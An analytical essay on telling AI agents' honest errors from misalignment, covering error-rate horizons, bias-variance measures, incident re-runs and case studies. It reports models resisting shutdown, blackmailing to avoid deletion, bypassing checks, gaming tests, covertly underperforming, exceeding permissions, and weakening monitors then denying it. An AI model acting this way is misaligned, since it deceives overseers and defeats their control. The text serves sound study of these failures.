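Ord offered the constant rate as a starting assumption, and it fitted the early data reasonably well. It implies that a model's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered within the noise. Human performance did not fit a constant rate. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant rate predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%.

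Claude Opus 4.5 also fitted a constant error rate poorly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, where a constant rate predicts 93 minutes. Its 50% horizon was almost five times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but its 80% horizon was less than twice as long. Anyone relying on the 50% horizon would have greatly overestimated how much more dependable the model had become on short tasks. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon later rose quickly, reaching 4 hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

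In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant failure rate because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which replaces t/h in the formula with (t/h)^k. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and appears to decline as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for humans. Agents therefore do better than the constant rate predicts on tasks beyond their horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

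The correction is large for short tasks. With k at 0.6, an agent with a 27-hour horizon fails 6% of half-hour tasks instead of 1.3%, and an agent with a one-hour horizon fails 37% instead of 29%. The ratio between their failure rates falls from 23 to 6.

The two curves give very different estimates for rare errors. At a constant error rate, an agent with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 99.9% of the time on tasks of up to 2.3 minutes. With k at 0.6, that limit falls to under two seconds. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that their tasks could not measure very high success rates. Look-alike errors may occur only a few times in 10,000 tasks, so a time horizon is a poor basis for estimating their frequency, even if the curve fits well near 50%.

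A declining curve does not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, because some tasks are harder per hour than others. Among the longest tasks, nearly all the successes come from the easier kind, so the curve flattens even if the failure rate within each task is constant. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that horizon curves like these are compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays level or rises during a task.

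If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, succeeding in both of two attempts at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding in one attempt at a two-hour task. In METR's larger data set, Zhao's estimate for the median frontier model implies that two successes at a one-hour task were as likely as one success at a task of about 86 minutes. This suggests that the failure rate rises during the task.

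The evidence for a rising rate is still weak. Zhao found one for all five frontier models in METR's older data, using attempts from separate batches. In the newer data, it disappeared for all ten frontier models when Zhao kept only the tasks whose human times came from timed attempts. A rising rate could also occur because early mistakes lead to later ones or because long tasks are harder for agents than the human times suggest. Zhao proposes running the same task at several lengths to find out which. Without such a test, an investigator has no good reason to treat an error in the tenth hour of a job as more or less likely than one in the first.

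The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Within that range, errors per task are a better guide than errors per hour, because an AI is only slightly more likely to fail at a task several times as long.

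### Failures on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports estimated success rates for agents on research tasks given to them by OpenAI staff. On tasks that need two to four hours of human work, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. If the failure rate is constant within a task and the typical task length did not change, both results imply that failures per hour nearly halved in seven months.

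Agents succeeded on the longer tasks more often than Ord's first model predicts. If typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours, 46% success on the shorter ones implies 21% on the longer ones, well below the 35% that OpenAI estimated. The difference is in the direction Hamilton found, but it may arise because researchers choose their long assignments more carefully.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement over time may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If staff learned to keep unsuitable jobs for themselves, failures would fall even if the agent stayed the same. An investigator should look for the same effect in any company's error log, especially because success varies widely with the type of task.

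The tasks agents can complete reliably are also much shorter in real work than in METR's tests. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, whereas estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Judging whether ordinary errors are falling requires the same allowance, because failure on a task nobody could have completed is weak evidence of how often an agent makes mistakes.

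Models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Errors of judgement can look deliberate. If they are falling more slowly than coding errors, mistakes that look deliberate will make up a growing share of those that remain.

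### Reliability and accuracy

Two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, first released in February 2026) measures those differences. The later conference version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It tests them on GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The paper uses only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

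Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail. They asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

| Dimension | What it covers | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, steps and cost | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether success survives faults, new formats and reworded instructions | Already high for faults and formats, with modest gains on rewording |
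| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches results and separates successes from failures | Closer match to results, but better separation only on τ-bench |
| Safety | How often agents break set rules, and how serious the breaches are | Markedly fewer breaches, most of them low to moderate in severity |

Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. It excludes safety because averaging would hide rare but serious breaches.

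Errors can keep falling while a reliability score stays flat. Rabanser and colleagues designed their reliability measures to be independent of accuracy. They score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1, while a successor that succeeds nine times out of ten scores only 0.64, even though it fails a tenth as often. Consistency helps to show whether the remaining errors are random, but it is not an error rate.

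The safety result is more useful for judging incidents. A language model checked the agents' τ-bench transcripts for unauthorised changes, wrong charges or refunds, missing identity checks and workarounds of company policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and wrong charges or refunds remained the most common violation. An agent that mistakenly changes a booking without permission could easily look as though it had ignored its instructions, so some errors that resemble misconduct have probably become rarer. However, the evidence comes from only 26 tasks in one kind of work. The check also did not establish whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule, so the drop could reflect fewer misaligned actions as well as fewer mistakes.

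### Errors that nobody counts

The odds depend on how often look-alike errors occur in actual use, and no developer publishes that rate. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, note that failure records rarely include exposure, which is also missing from the reports Zhong and colleagues collected. They want public registries to give the number of systems in use and the task-hours or tool calls behind each set of incidents. Because those figures are missing, they use incident reports only to classify causes. They also warn that evidence about one configuration may not hold after the model, prompt or tools change, so even a well-measured rate can quickly become outdated.

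Failures per hour have clearly fallen on software tasks that a program can check, and probably on research work at OpenAI. Failures per task have fallen less where people now give agents longer tasks, and in some workplaces they may not have fallen at all. In one small customer-service test, agents break explicit rules less often than before, but their results vary almost as much between attempts. None of these figures should be used directly in the formula as the rate of look-alike errors.

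The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In the worked example, the probability of misalignment was 17% for the older model. It would rise to 29% if look-alike errors halved, as failures per hour roughly did at OpenAI, and to 84% if they fell 27-fold, in line with METR's horizons. The two higher figures assume that misaligned actions are as common as before. A developer could narrow the range by giving the old and new models the same jobs and counting how often each deletes a file it was told to keep.

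## Whether the remaining errors are random or consistent

Giving an agent the same job many times also shows whether it fails the same way each time. A model that pursues a goal its developer did not intend should keep erring in one direction, while a random mistake should appear in some runs and not others. If most of the errors left in stronger models are random, a suspicious action that recurs is harder to explain as a mistake.

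In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error is consistent and how much is random. They wanted to know whether very capable models will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", taking actions that serve no goal.

### Bias and variance

The measurement uses a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the separate answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error-incoherence:

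error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

At 0, the model behaves the same way every time, so any error is consistent. At 1, all of the error comes from scatter.

Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question 30 times. The options are A to D, and A is right. We can write each reply as four numbers, 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If the model picks A 6 times and B 24 times, its average reply is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The right reply is 1 for A and 0 for the others, so bias² is 0.8² + 0.8², or 1.28. The variance is the average squared distance between the 30 replies and their average, which is 0.32. The total error is the sum of the two, 1.6, and variance makes up 20% of it.

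| 30 replies (A is right) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| 6 A, 24 B | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 6 A, 8 B, 8 C, 8 D | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.6 | 47% |
| 27 A, 3 B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 90% |

The two models with 24 wrong replies have the same total error, but more of it is variance when the wrong replies are spread over three options. The model in the last row is rarely wrong and always picks B when it is, yet 90% of its error counts as variance. In general, if a model gives the same wrong answer in a fraction q of its runs and the right answer in the rest, bias² is 2q², variance is 2q(1 − q), and the error-incoherence is 1 − q.

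A rare error therefore counts almost entirely as variance, even if it takes the same form whenever it occurs. If a model knowingly deleted a protected file in one run out of 1,000, this calculation would class 99.9% of the error as variance. "Random" here means only that the outcome differs from run to run, so a random action can still be deliberate.

The example uses the Brier score, which is based on squared distances. For their main multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues used a version based on logarithms and asked the commercial models for the probability of each option, so that a model could express doubt. They found similar patterns with the Brier score and with ordinary one-letter answers.

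### Longer work and larger models

The researchers tested models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In SWE-bench, agents tried to fix bugs in real software, and the researchers recorded which automated tests the resulting code passed. They also asked safety questions from Model-Written Evals, about topics such as self-preservation and whether the model would accept changes to its training goals. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all current in mid-2025 but far behind the best models now. The researchers ran each model on each question or task at least 30 times.

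Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how much a model wrote while reasoning, or by how many actions it took on SWE-bench, and found that error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, was higher in the groups with longer work. On one safety question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers in almost every sample. They chose that question because its variance was among the highest in the set, but it shows how misleading a single alarming reply can be.

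The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. On the easiest MMLU questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but on the hardest questions their variance shrank more slowly than their bias. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, while in Meta's Llama 3 models variance's share of the error did not rise with size on the hardest questions.

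Rabanser and colleagues, whose tests included models from 2026, also found that smaller models were often as consistent from run to run as larger ones, or more so. This may be because a larger model can approach a task in more ways. Their consistency score does not separate bias from variance, so their result only partly supports the earlier finding.

Some of the consistent errors on easy questions may come from mistakes in the answer keys, which Hägele and colleagues assumed had none. If the key to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly every time looks consistently wrong. Rabanser and colleagues left out airline tasks that had wrong keys.

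The synthetic experiment avoided this problem by using a task with an exact solution. Hägele and colleagues wrote a simple optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They trained small language models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict the optimiser's next step, then let each model follow its own predictions from thousands of starting points. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so the larger models' predictions were nearly right on average but still inconsistent. The researchers took this as a sign that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

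Averaging several attempts reduces the random part of the error. If E attempts are independent, averaging them divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini on GPQA, using groups of up to 32 answers. In the example with 6 As and 24 Bs, averaging groups of eight would cut variance from 0.32 to 0.04 and leave bias² at 1.28, so error-incoherence would fall from 20% to 3%. An investigator can apply the same principle to actions that can't be averaged, such as deleting a file, by repeating the incident in a sandbox to see which part of the behaviour is consistent.

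Hägele and colleagues tentatively concluded from these results that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. If so, random slips will make up a large share of stronger models' errors on long tasks.

### Objections to the conclusion

Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it doesn't show how large the consistent part is. If an agent takes on harder work and its bias² rises from 1 to 2 while its variance rises from 1 to 8, its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, even though the consistent part of its error has doubled. Hägele and colleagues reply that they set out to separate the type of error from its rate, and they reworded their summary after criticism to make this clearer. That is a fair defence of the measure, but the odds for a suspicious incident depend on the rates.

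Models also write more on hard questions and make more slips on them, but there is no obvious reason why an unwanted goal should be more common on hard questions. The random share of errors would then rise with reasoning length even if long reasoning did no harm. To test for this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median length. They found much higher error-incoherence in the longer half, although both halves were about equally accurate. Allowing a model a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect and usually lowered error-incoherence.

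This comparison rules out the simplest version of the objection, but not every version. On some questions, a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the four answers, while a long one can lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then scatter more because of the question, whichever model answered it. These tests strongly support the link between length and scatter, but its cause is uncertain.

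Bias can also occur without misalignment. A model that always misreads the same phrase is biased, and so is a broken program that prints B in answer to every question. The smallest models in the synthetic experiment missed the target because they lacked skill, not because they were pursuing a different one. Their falling bias is therefore weak evidence about whether a capable model will adopt the wrong goal.

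The framework's most serious gap concerns strategic deception. It counts a deceptive model as biased because the model keeps producing an outcome its developers did not want, but this requires the model to produce that outcome during the test. A model that gives safe answers whenever it detects signs of a test would add nothing to either part of the measured error. One that misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught could look erratic to anyone who didn't know its rule. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they needed tasks with known targets, which limits what they can conclude about hidden objectives.

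The measure also compares separate runs, whereas an incident looks deliberate because of what happens within one run. An agent may misread an instruction by chance at the start of a job and then act on the misreading competently for hours, so that every step in the log serves the same wrong goal. If the misreading occurs in only one run out of 50, the error is nearly all variance, even though the log of that run looks deliberate.

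Hägele and colleagues give a warning of their own about badly chosen training goals. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = gap between behaviour and the training goal + gap between the training goal and what the developers wanted

Greater capability should reduce both the variance and the gap between a model's behaviour and its training goal. It does not correct a training goal that was wrong from the start, so errors from a wrong goal could come to make up most of the total. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests, for example, might learn to rig the tests and do so more dependably as it improves. The researchers believed that their own tasks had no serious fault of this kind, so their results cannot show how large the problem is elsewhere. They recommend more work on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in ways the developers did not intend.

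### Running an incident again

To find out whether an action was a one-off, an investigator can recreate the situation and let the model act again. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* lists the full message history and a snapshot of the file system as the minimum needed for this. If the agent used live websites or other outside services, the investigator may have to simulate their responses, and a model that notices the simulation may behave differently.

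Many failures will not recur even in a faithful copy. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of agents that operate a desktop computer. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% all ten times, so it both succeeded and failed on roughly 42% of the tasks.

Turning off the randomness in a model's choice of words does not make its results consistent. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this for three smaller models, two became more reliable and one became less reliable, and all three still succeeded on some attempts at a task and failed on others. Small details of the setting also matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61% of tasks on all three attempts, but only 56% after purely cosmetic changes to the screen.

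An action may have been deliberate even if it does not recur. If a model takes an action in a fraction p of runs, the chance of not seeing it in n re-runs is (1 − p)^n. Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed the blocked commit in 13% of runs, apparently to save itself work. An investigator who saw one such run and repeated it ten times would have a 25% chance of never seeing the bypass again.

If an action doesn't recur in 30 re-runs, its rate is unlikely to be above 10%. But if it occurs once in 1,000 runs, 30 re-runs would miss it 97% of the time. Rates that low are quite possible, because monitors pick suspicious incidents out of very large numbers of runs. Hägele and colleagues found that 30 samples were enough for stable averages over a whole set of questions, but they caution that 30 may not be enough for a single question.

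Recurrence is stronger evidence of misalignment when ordinary errors recur less often. Take the older model from the worked example, where the odds of misalignment are 1 to 5, a probability of 17%. Suppose that 60% of its look-alike misaligned actions would recur in most re-runs, and 30% of its look-alike errors would. (These figures are invented.) If the action recurs in most re-runs, the odds double and the probability rises to 29%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 10%.

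Now suppose that only 10% of look-alike errors recur, because most of them are random slips. Recurrence then multiplies the odds by six and raises the probability to 55%. If the pattern in *The Hot Mess of AI* holds for look-alike errors, recurrence should be stronger evidence after a long, difficult job than after an easy one, because more of a large model's remaining errors are consistent on easy jobs. No one has measured these shares for real incidents.

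Consistent misunderstandings are common enough that an incident's recurrence is inconclusive. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that, in more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on the wording and position of the instruction to allow shutdown. In a follow-up in a similar setting, described in the forensics post, Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced the behaviour to confusion over whether the task or the shutdown instruction took priority. The behaviour disappeared when they told the models that shutdown did.

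In a test of whether models would deliberately do badly at mathematics, DeepSeek R1 often misread a document about the consequences of a high score as an instruction to underperform. Every re-run would include the document, so the same misreading could recur.

Changing one thing at a time is therefore more informative than repeating the incident unchanged. An unclear instruction is a good first thing to change. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues spelled out what counted as success, the GPT-5 agent solved 58% of tasks in all three attempts, up from 45%. Suppose that a clearer instruction would stop 80% of recurring look-alike errors but only 40% of recurring misaligned actions. An investigator who put the probability of misalignment at 29% after seeing the action recur would raise it to 55% if the action persisted under the clearer wording, and lower it to 17% if the action stopped.

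The probability does not drop to zero when the action stops, because a clearer instruction can also stop a model that understood the original one. In the shutdown tests, a model might have known that the user wanted it to allow the shutdown and put the task first anyway. A firmer order could have changed its choice without correcting any misunderstanding. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result makes a strong survival drive unlikely in that setting, but it is weaker evidence about what the models knew when they disobeyed.

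An investigator can also keep the record of a run up to a chosen sentence and let the model continue from there. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this with four open-weight models in a fictional scenario where a model can resort to blackmail. For each model, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that had ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences in which the model formed a plan had more influence.

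A damning sentence in one record may therefore have had little to do with why the model acted. The blackmail still wasn't an ordinary error, since a model that planned a threat and wrote it out almost certainly noticed what it was doing. Likewise, a line acknowledging that a file had to stay is evidence of what the agent knew, even if the agent also deletes the file in re-runs without that line.

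## Which innocent explanations lose weight in stronger models

"It was only a mistake" covers several causes. An agent may mistype a path, or not know that a tilde stands for the home directory. It may know what its command does but misread an instruction, or read a permission too broadly. It may mistake a real setting for a test. Or it may understand every instruction but choose badly when two of them conflict.

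Improvements in the model should affect these causes differently. Slips and gaps in knowledge should fall fastest because they depend mostly on the model's skill. Misreadings should fall more slowly because they also depend on how clearly users write, which a better model doesn't change. Conflicts between instructions may even become more common, because people give stronger agents longer jobs with more rules attached.

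### Ten cases with innocent explanations

In *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, the forensics post, researchers list ten cases in which a model's behaviour looked alarming and a closer look turned up a benign cause. Sorted by cause, they look like this:

| Cause | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Slip, or lack of skill or knowledge | None | 0 |
| Misread or unclear instruction | DeepSeek R1 took a document about the consequences of a high score as an order to underperform. Gemini 3 Pro broke a rule about tools when a tool failed. | 2 |
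| Setting taken for an attack, a puzzle or a test | Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after taking planted text in the real ones for a prompt injection. Claude 4.5 models refused some safety research, possibly suspecting a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro treated tests as puzzles or simulations. Gemini models recognised a test for a particular bad action and took the action on purpose. | 4 |
| Poor judgement between competing aims | Models disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed someone to avoid deletion. Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive steps to reach users' goals. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote the answers to practice questions into a prompt that was meant to improve general problem-solving. | 4 |

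Six of the ten cases came from misreading an instruction or a setting, four from poor judgement, and none from plain inability. Some could be classified differently. The shutdown case also involved an unclear instruction, and counting it as a misreading would make the split seven to three. Kimi's shortcut comes closest to a lack of skill, but Kimi could see the problem when prompted, since it stopped taking the shortcut once the harness made it write down after each turn whether it was running that risk.

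The absence of slips from the ten cases doesn't show that slips are rare. When an agent gets a variable wrong and deletes a home directory, people can usually tell what happened from the command, so nobody needs to run experiments. The ten cases are therefore more relevant to incidents that still look suspicious after someone has read the logs.

### A conflict over shutdown

The shutdown case has the most detailed numbers. In their follow-up, written up in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve a series of maths problems. The model ran a command to get each problem and had to submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the machine down. If the model obeyed, it would lose the chance to submit its work. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times.

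| What the user's first message said about shutdown | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and the model should keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates the resistance, because the researchers counted any other action as non-compliance, even saving work or submitting answers early. After an advance warning, the model sometimes did something more serious, such as trying to rename the shutdown script or remove the permission to run it. In 89% of the runs where it disobeyed after such a warning, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

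Google DeepMind saw this more as evidence of accident risk than of misalignment. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with the clearest wording. Confusion is a strong explanation for the runs without a warning, where the model had to guess which instruction mattered more, but a weaker one for the runs where the user had already told the model to comply and it tampered with the script anyway.

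Other researchers could not remove the behaviour completely. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs after one clarification of the instruction, and in 2% after they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Google DeepMind's wording also told the model how to comply, by requesting the next problem, which may explain the different results. But 2% is still a hundred times the rate of look-alike errors assumed for the older model in the worked example. Even 1,000 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000.

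A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that the models had recognised shutdown as an obstacle to their goals but gave a direct order higher priority. On that view, clearer wording suppresses one harmful method but leaves the reasoning behind it in place. One of the researchers replied that the model's attempt to finish its current task was enough to explain the results, without a general tendency towards self-preservation learned in training. Both sides accept that the model was trying to finish its task, but they disagree about what would happen in other settings.

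### Blackmail and one line of a prompt

The forensics post also reports a test by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion and could blackmail someone to prevent it. The model blackmailed the person in 86% of runs when the prompt told it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and in 18% when the researchers removed that instruction.

One line of the prompt therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the blackmail. An investigator who saw one case under the original prompt could reasonably conclude that the model would probably not have blackmailed anyone without that line. But the model still did so in nearly one run in five after the line was removed, which is a lot. In Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, researchers removed a nearly identical sentence from a similar scenario, and Gemini still sent blackmail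 emails in some runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 handled the researchers' scenarios as intended.

The remaining 18% need not come from a wish to survive either. Aditya and Gerson studied why Kimi K2.5 sometimes warned investors about a company's surveillance business when asked to improve a funding email. Removing the ethical concerns from the documents cut the warnings from 65% to 35% of runs. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several concerns together, so removing one cause at a time can miss causes that overlap.

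Hopman and colleagues' result makes a strong, persistent survival drive less likely, but it does not show that the model thought the user would approve of blackmail. In the list of ten, "benign" often means that investigators ruled out a sinister motive, not that they showed the model didn't realise it was breaking a rule.

### Breaking a rule on purpose

A dispute over Gemini 3 Pro is about that difference. *Is Gemini 3 scheming in the wild* studied a currency-conversion agent from an official Google course. The agent's prompt banned it from doing arithmetic and told it to use a calculation tool instead. The paper examined 20 runs in which the tool returned a message with no number. Gemini worked out the final amount itself in 16 of them, and it never told the user that anything had gone wrong.

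A reader repeated the test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which broke the ban on arithmetic in every run. It never did so when a clearer prompt told it to stop and report a faulty tool. The researchers replied that the ban had been clear from the start and that the model's reasoning sometimes included an admission of breaking it. In a few runs, the reasoning even raised the option of calling the number a hallucination, though the researchers regard this evidence as ambiguous. They had not counted the admissions, and the reader warned that selected quotations can support almost any theory.

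The researchers have the stronger argument for the runs with an explicit admission. The original prompt may have left the model unsure what to do about a broken tool, but it knew it was not supposed to do the sum. By Shah and colleagues' definition, those runs were misaligned, even though a correct sum harms nobody. For runs without an admission, confusion is still a reasonable explanation.

Kimi K2 Thinking's bypass of the blocked commit was also intentional, though it is not one of the ten cases. In the 13% of runs where it bypassed the check, its reasoning often included how much work the errors would take to fix, and sometimes an argument that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

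The bypass was deliberate, but nobody has shown that it was misaligned, which would also require that Kimi knew the user would disapprove. Kimi didn't try to hide the shortcut, but that is only weak evidence that it didn't know. If a model that knew would try to hide its work 30% of the time, and a model that didn't know never would, then seeing no attempt would lower the probability that Kimi knew from 50% to 41%.

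### What changes with capability

Confusion is a less likely explanation for a suspicious incident in a stronger model. *Model Incrimination* reports that reward hacking was strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) similarly describes advanced models recognising a safety constraint and constructing reasons to break it. When a model writes down a rule and then argues for breaking it, the investigator can rule out the possibility that it missed the rule.

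Poor judgement between conflicting demands remains common. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave coding agents a specification and a test that contradicted it. Gemini 3.6 Flash broke the specification to pass the test in all 120 runs, and Kimi K3 did so in 83 (69%). Both models knew what a shortcut is. Given 200 written dilemmas, Kimi never chose the shortcut and Gemini chose it twice.

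In 70 of its 83 violations, Kimi K3 openly explained that the test conflicted with the specification and asked the team to correct the test. This fits a bad choice between two demands much better than an attempt to deceive. The model broke the specification in 57 of 60 runs without a "guardian" cue (a criminologist's term for a sign that someone is watching over things) and in 26 of 60 runs with one. It was equally skilled in both conditions, so lack of skill can't explain the difference.

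A newer model can also overstep its permissions more often. In simulated security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on third-party software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Astra did this much less often when the researchers told it that anything not listed was off limits. That suggests it had interpreted its permission too broadly, although its reasoning often recognised the limits before it exceeded them. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, since a weaker model is more likely to fail when it tries the same attack.

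Some of the milder explanations for suspicious behavior in strong models now assume that the model is holding something back. GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks when OpenAI framed them as safety research. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes a comment by Marcus Williams suggesting that the model found the tasks sketchy but didn't want to refuse openly.

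### Past exonerations as a prior

An investigator might start by assuming that the next alarming case will turn out like the ten, since they are the only sizeable set of cases that anyone has followed up in this way. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also urge caution after reviewing research on humanlike misbehaviour in AI. They argue that apparent deception may be role-play and that shutdown resistance may come from unclear instructions or an incentive to finish the task. For shutdown, however, they rely on the same Google DeepMind study as the forensics post, so they add no separate evidence on that case.

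The ten innocent cases don't show how often alarming behaviour is innocent, because the researchers compiled the list to show that such behaviour often has benign causes. A case that ended in a finding of misalignment would have been left out. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment failures in simulations, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Even if the ten were a random sample, up to about 26% of all such cases could be misaligned, because at that rate a sample of ten would still be entirely innocent about 5% of the time.

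The list also contains few of the everyday failures that users complain about. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overselling unfinished work, and says that AIs often cheat on very hard tasks without making this clear. When asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, the model typically admitted at once that it had not. So it may have known this, at some level, when it reported that it had finished. The author does not suspect deliberate sabotage and accepts that many of the examples could partly reflect limited ability. Still, clear exonerations would make up a smaller share of a list that included these failures.

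All ten cases also involve models older than GPT-6, several of them from 2025. If frontier models understand rules better and break them more strategically, these cases will overstate how often confusion explains their behavior.

The most serious objection applies to models that are both capable and misaligned, which the forensics post warns would probably act where they had plausible deniability. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators find a benign explanation in 95% of innocent cases and 10% of misaligned ones. Finding one then lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 10%. If a more careful model leaves a good excuse in 60% of its misaligned actions, the same finding lowers the probability only to 39%. The exonerations of weaker models can't show whether the 10% or the 60% rate applies to a stronger one.

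The ten cases are most useful for showing which explanations investigators should test before they blame a hidden goal: unclear priorities, suspected attacks and leading prompts. They don't provide a percentage for the formula.

### Agents that weakened their monitors

OpenAI disclosed a harder case in October 2026, in which two of its agents weakened an internal monitoring system while doing ordinary coding tasks. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One later wrongly denied removing a monitor.

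OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) adds that the company was assessing whether its models were more widely inclined to avoid monitoring.

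The agents probably didn't weaken the safeguards by accident, because both thought about the safeguards first. An agent may still have misread its permissions, or shown poor judgement by putting the coding instruction ahead of monitoring that it knew mattered. Nothing in the news reports indicates that either agent thought it was in a test. The false denial is harder to excuse, although an agent can lose track of what it did earlier in a job.

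The reasons the agents gave don't show whether they misread an instruction or wanted to escape monitoring and were looking for an excuse, because an agent would cite the instruction as permission in either case. OpenAI is testing for the second possibility.

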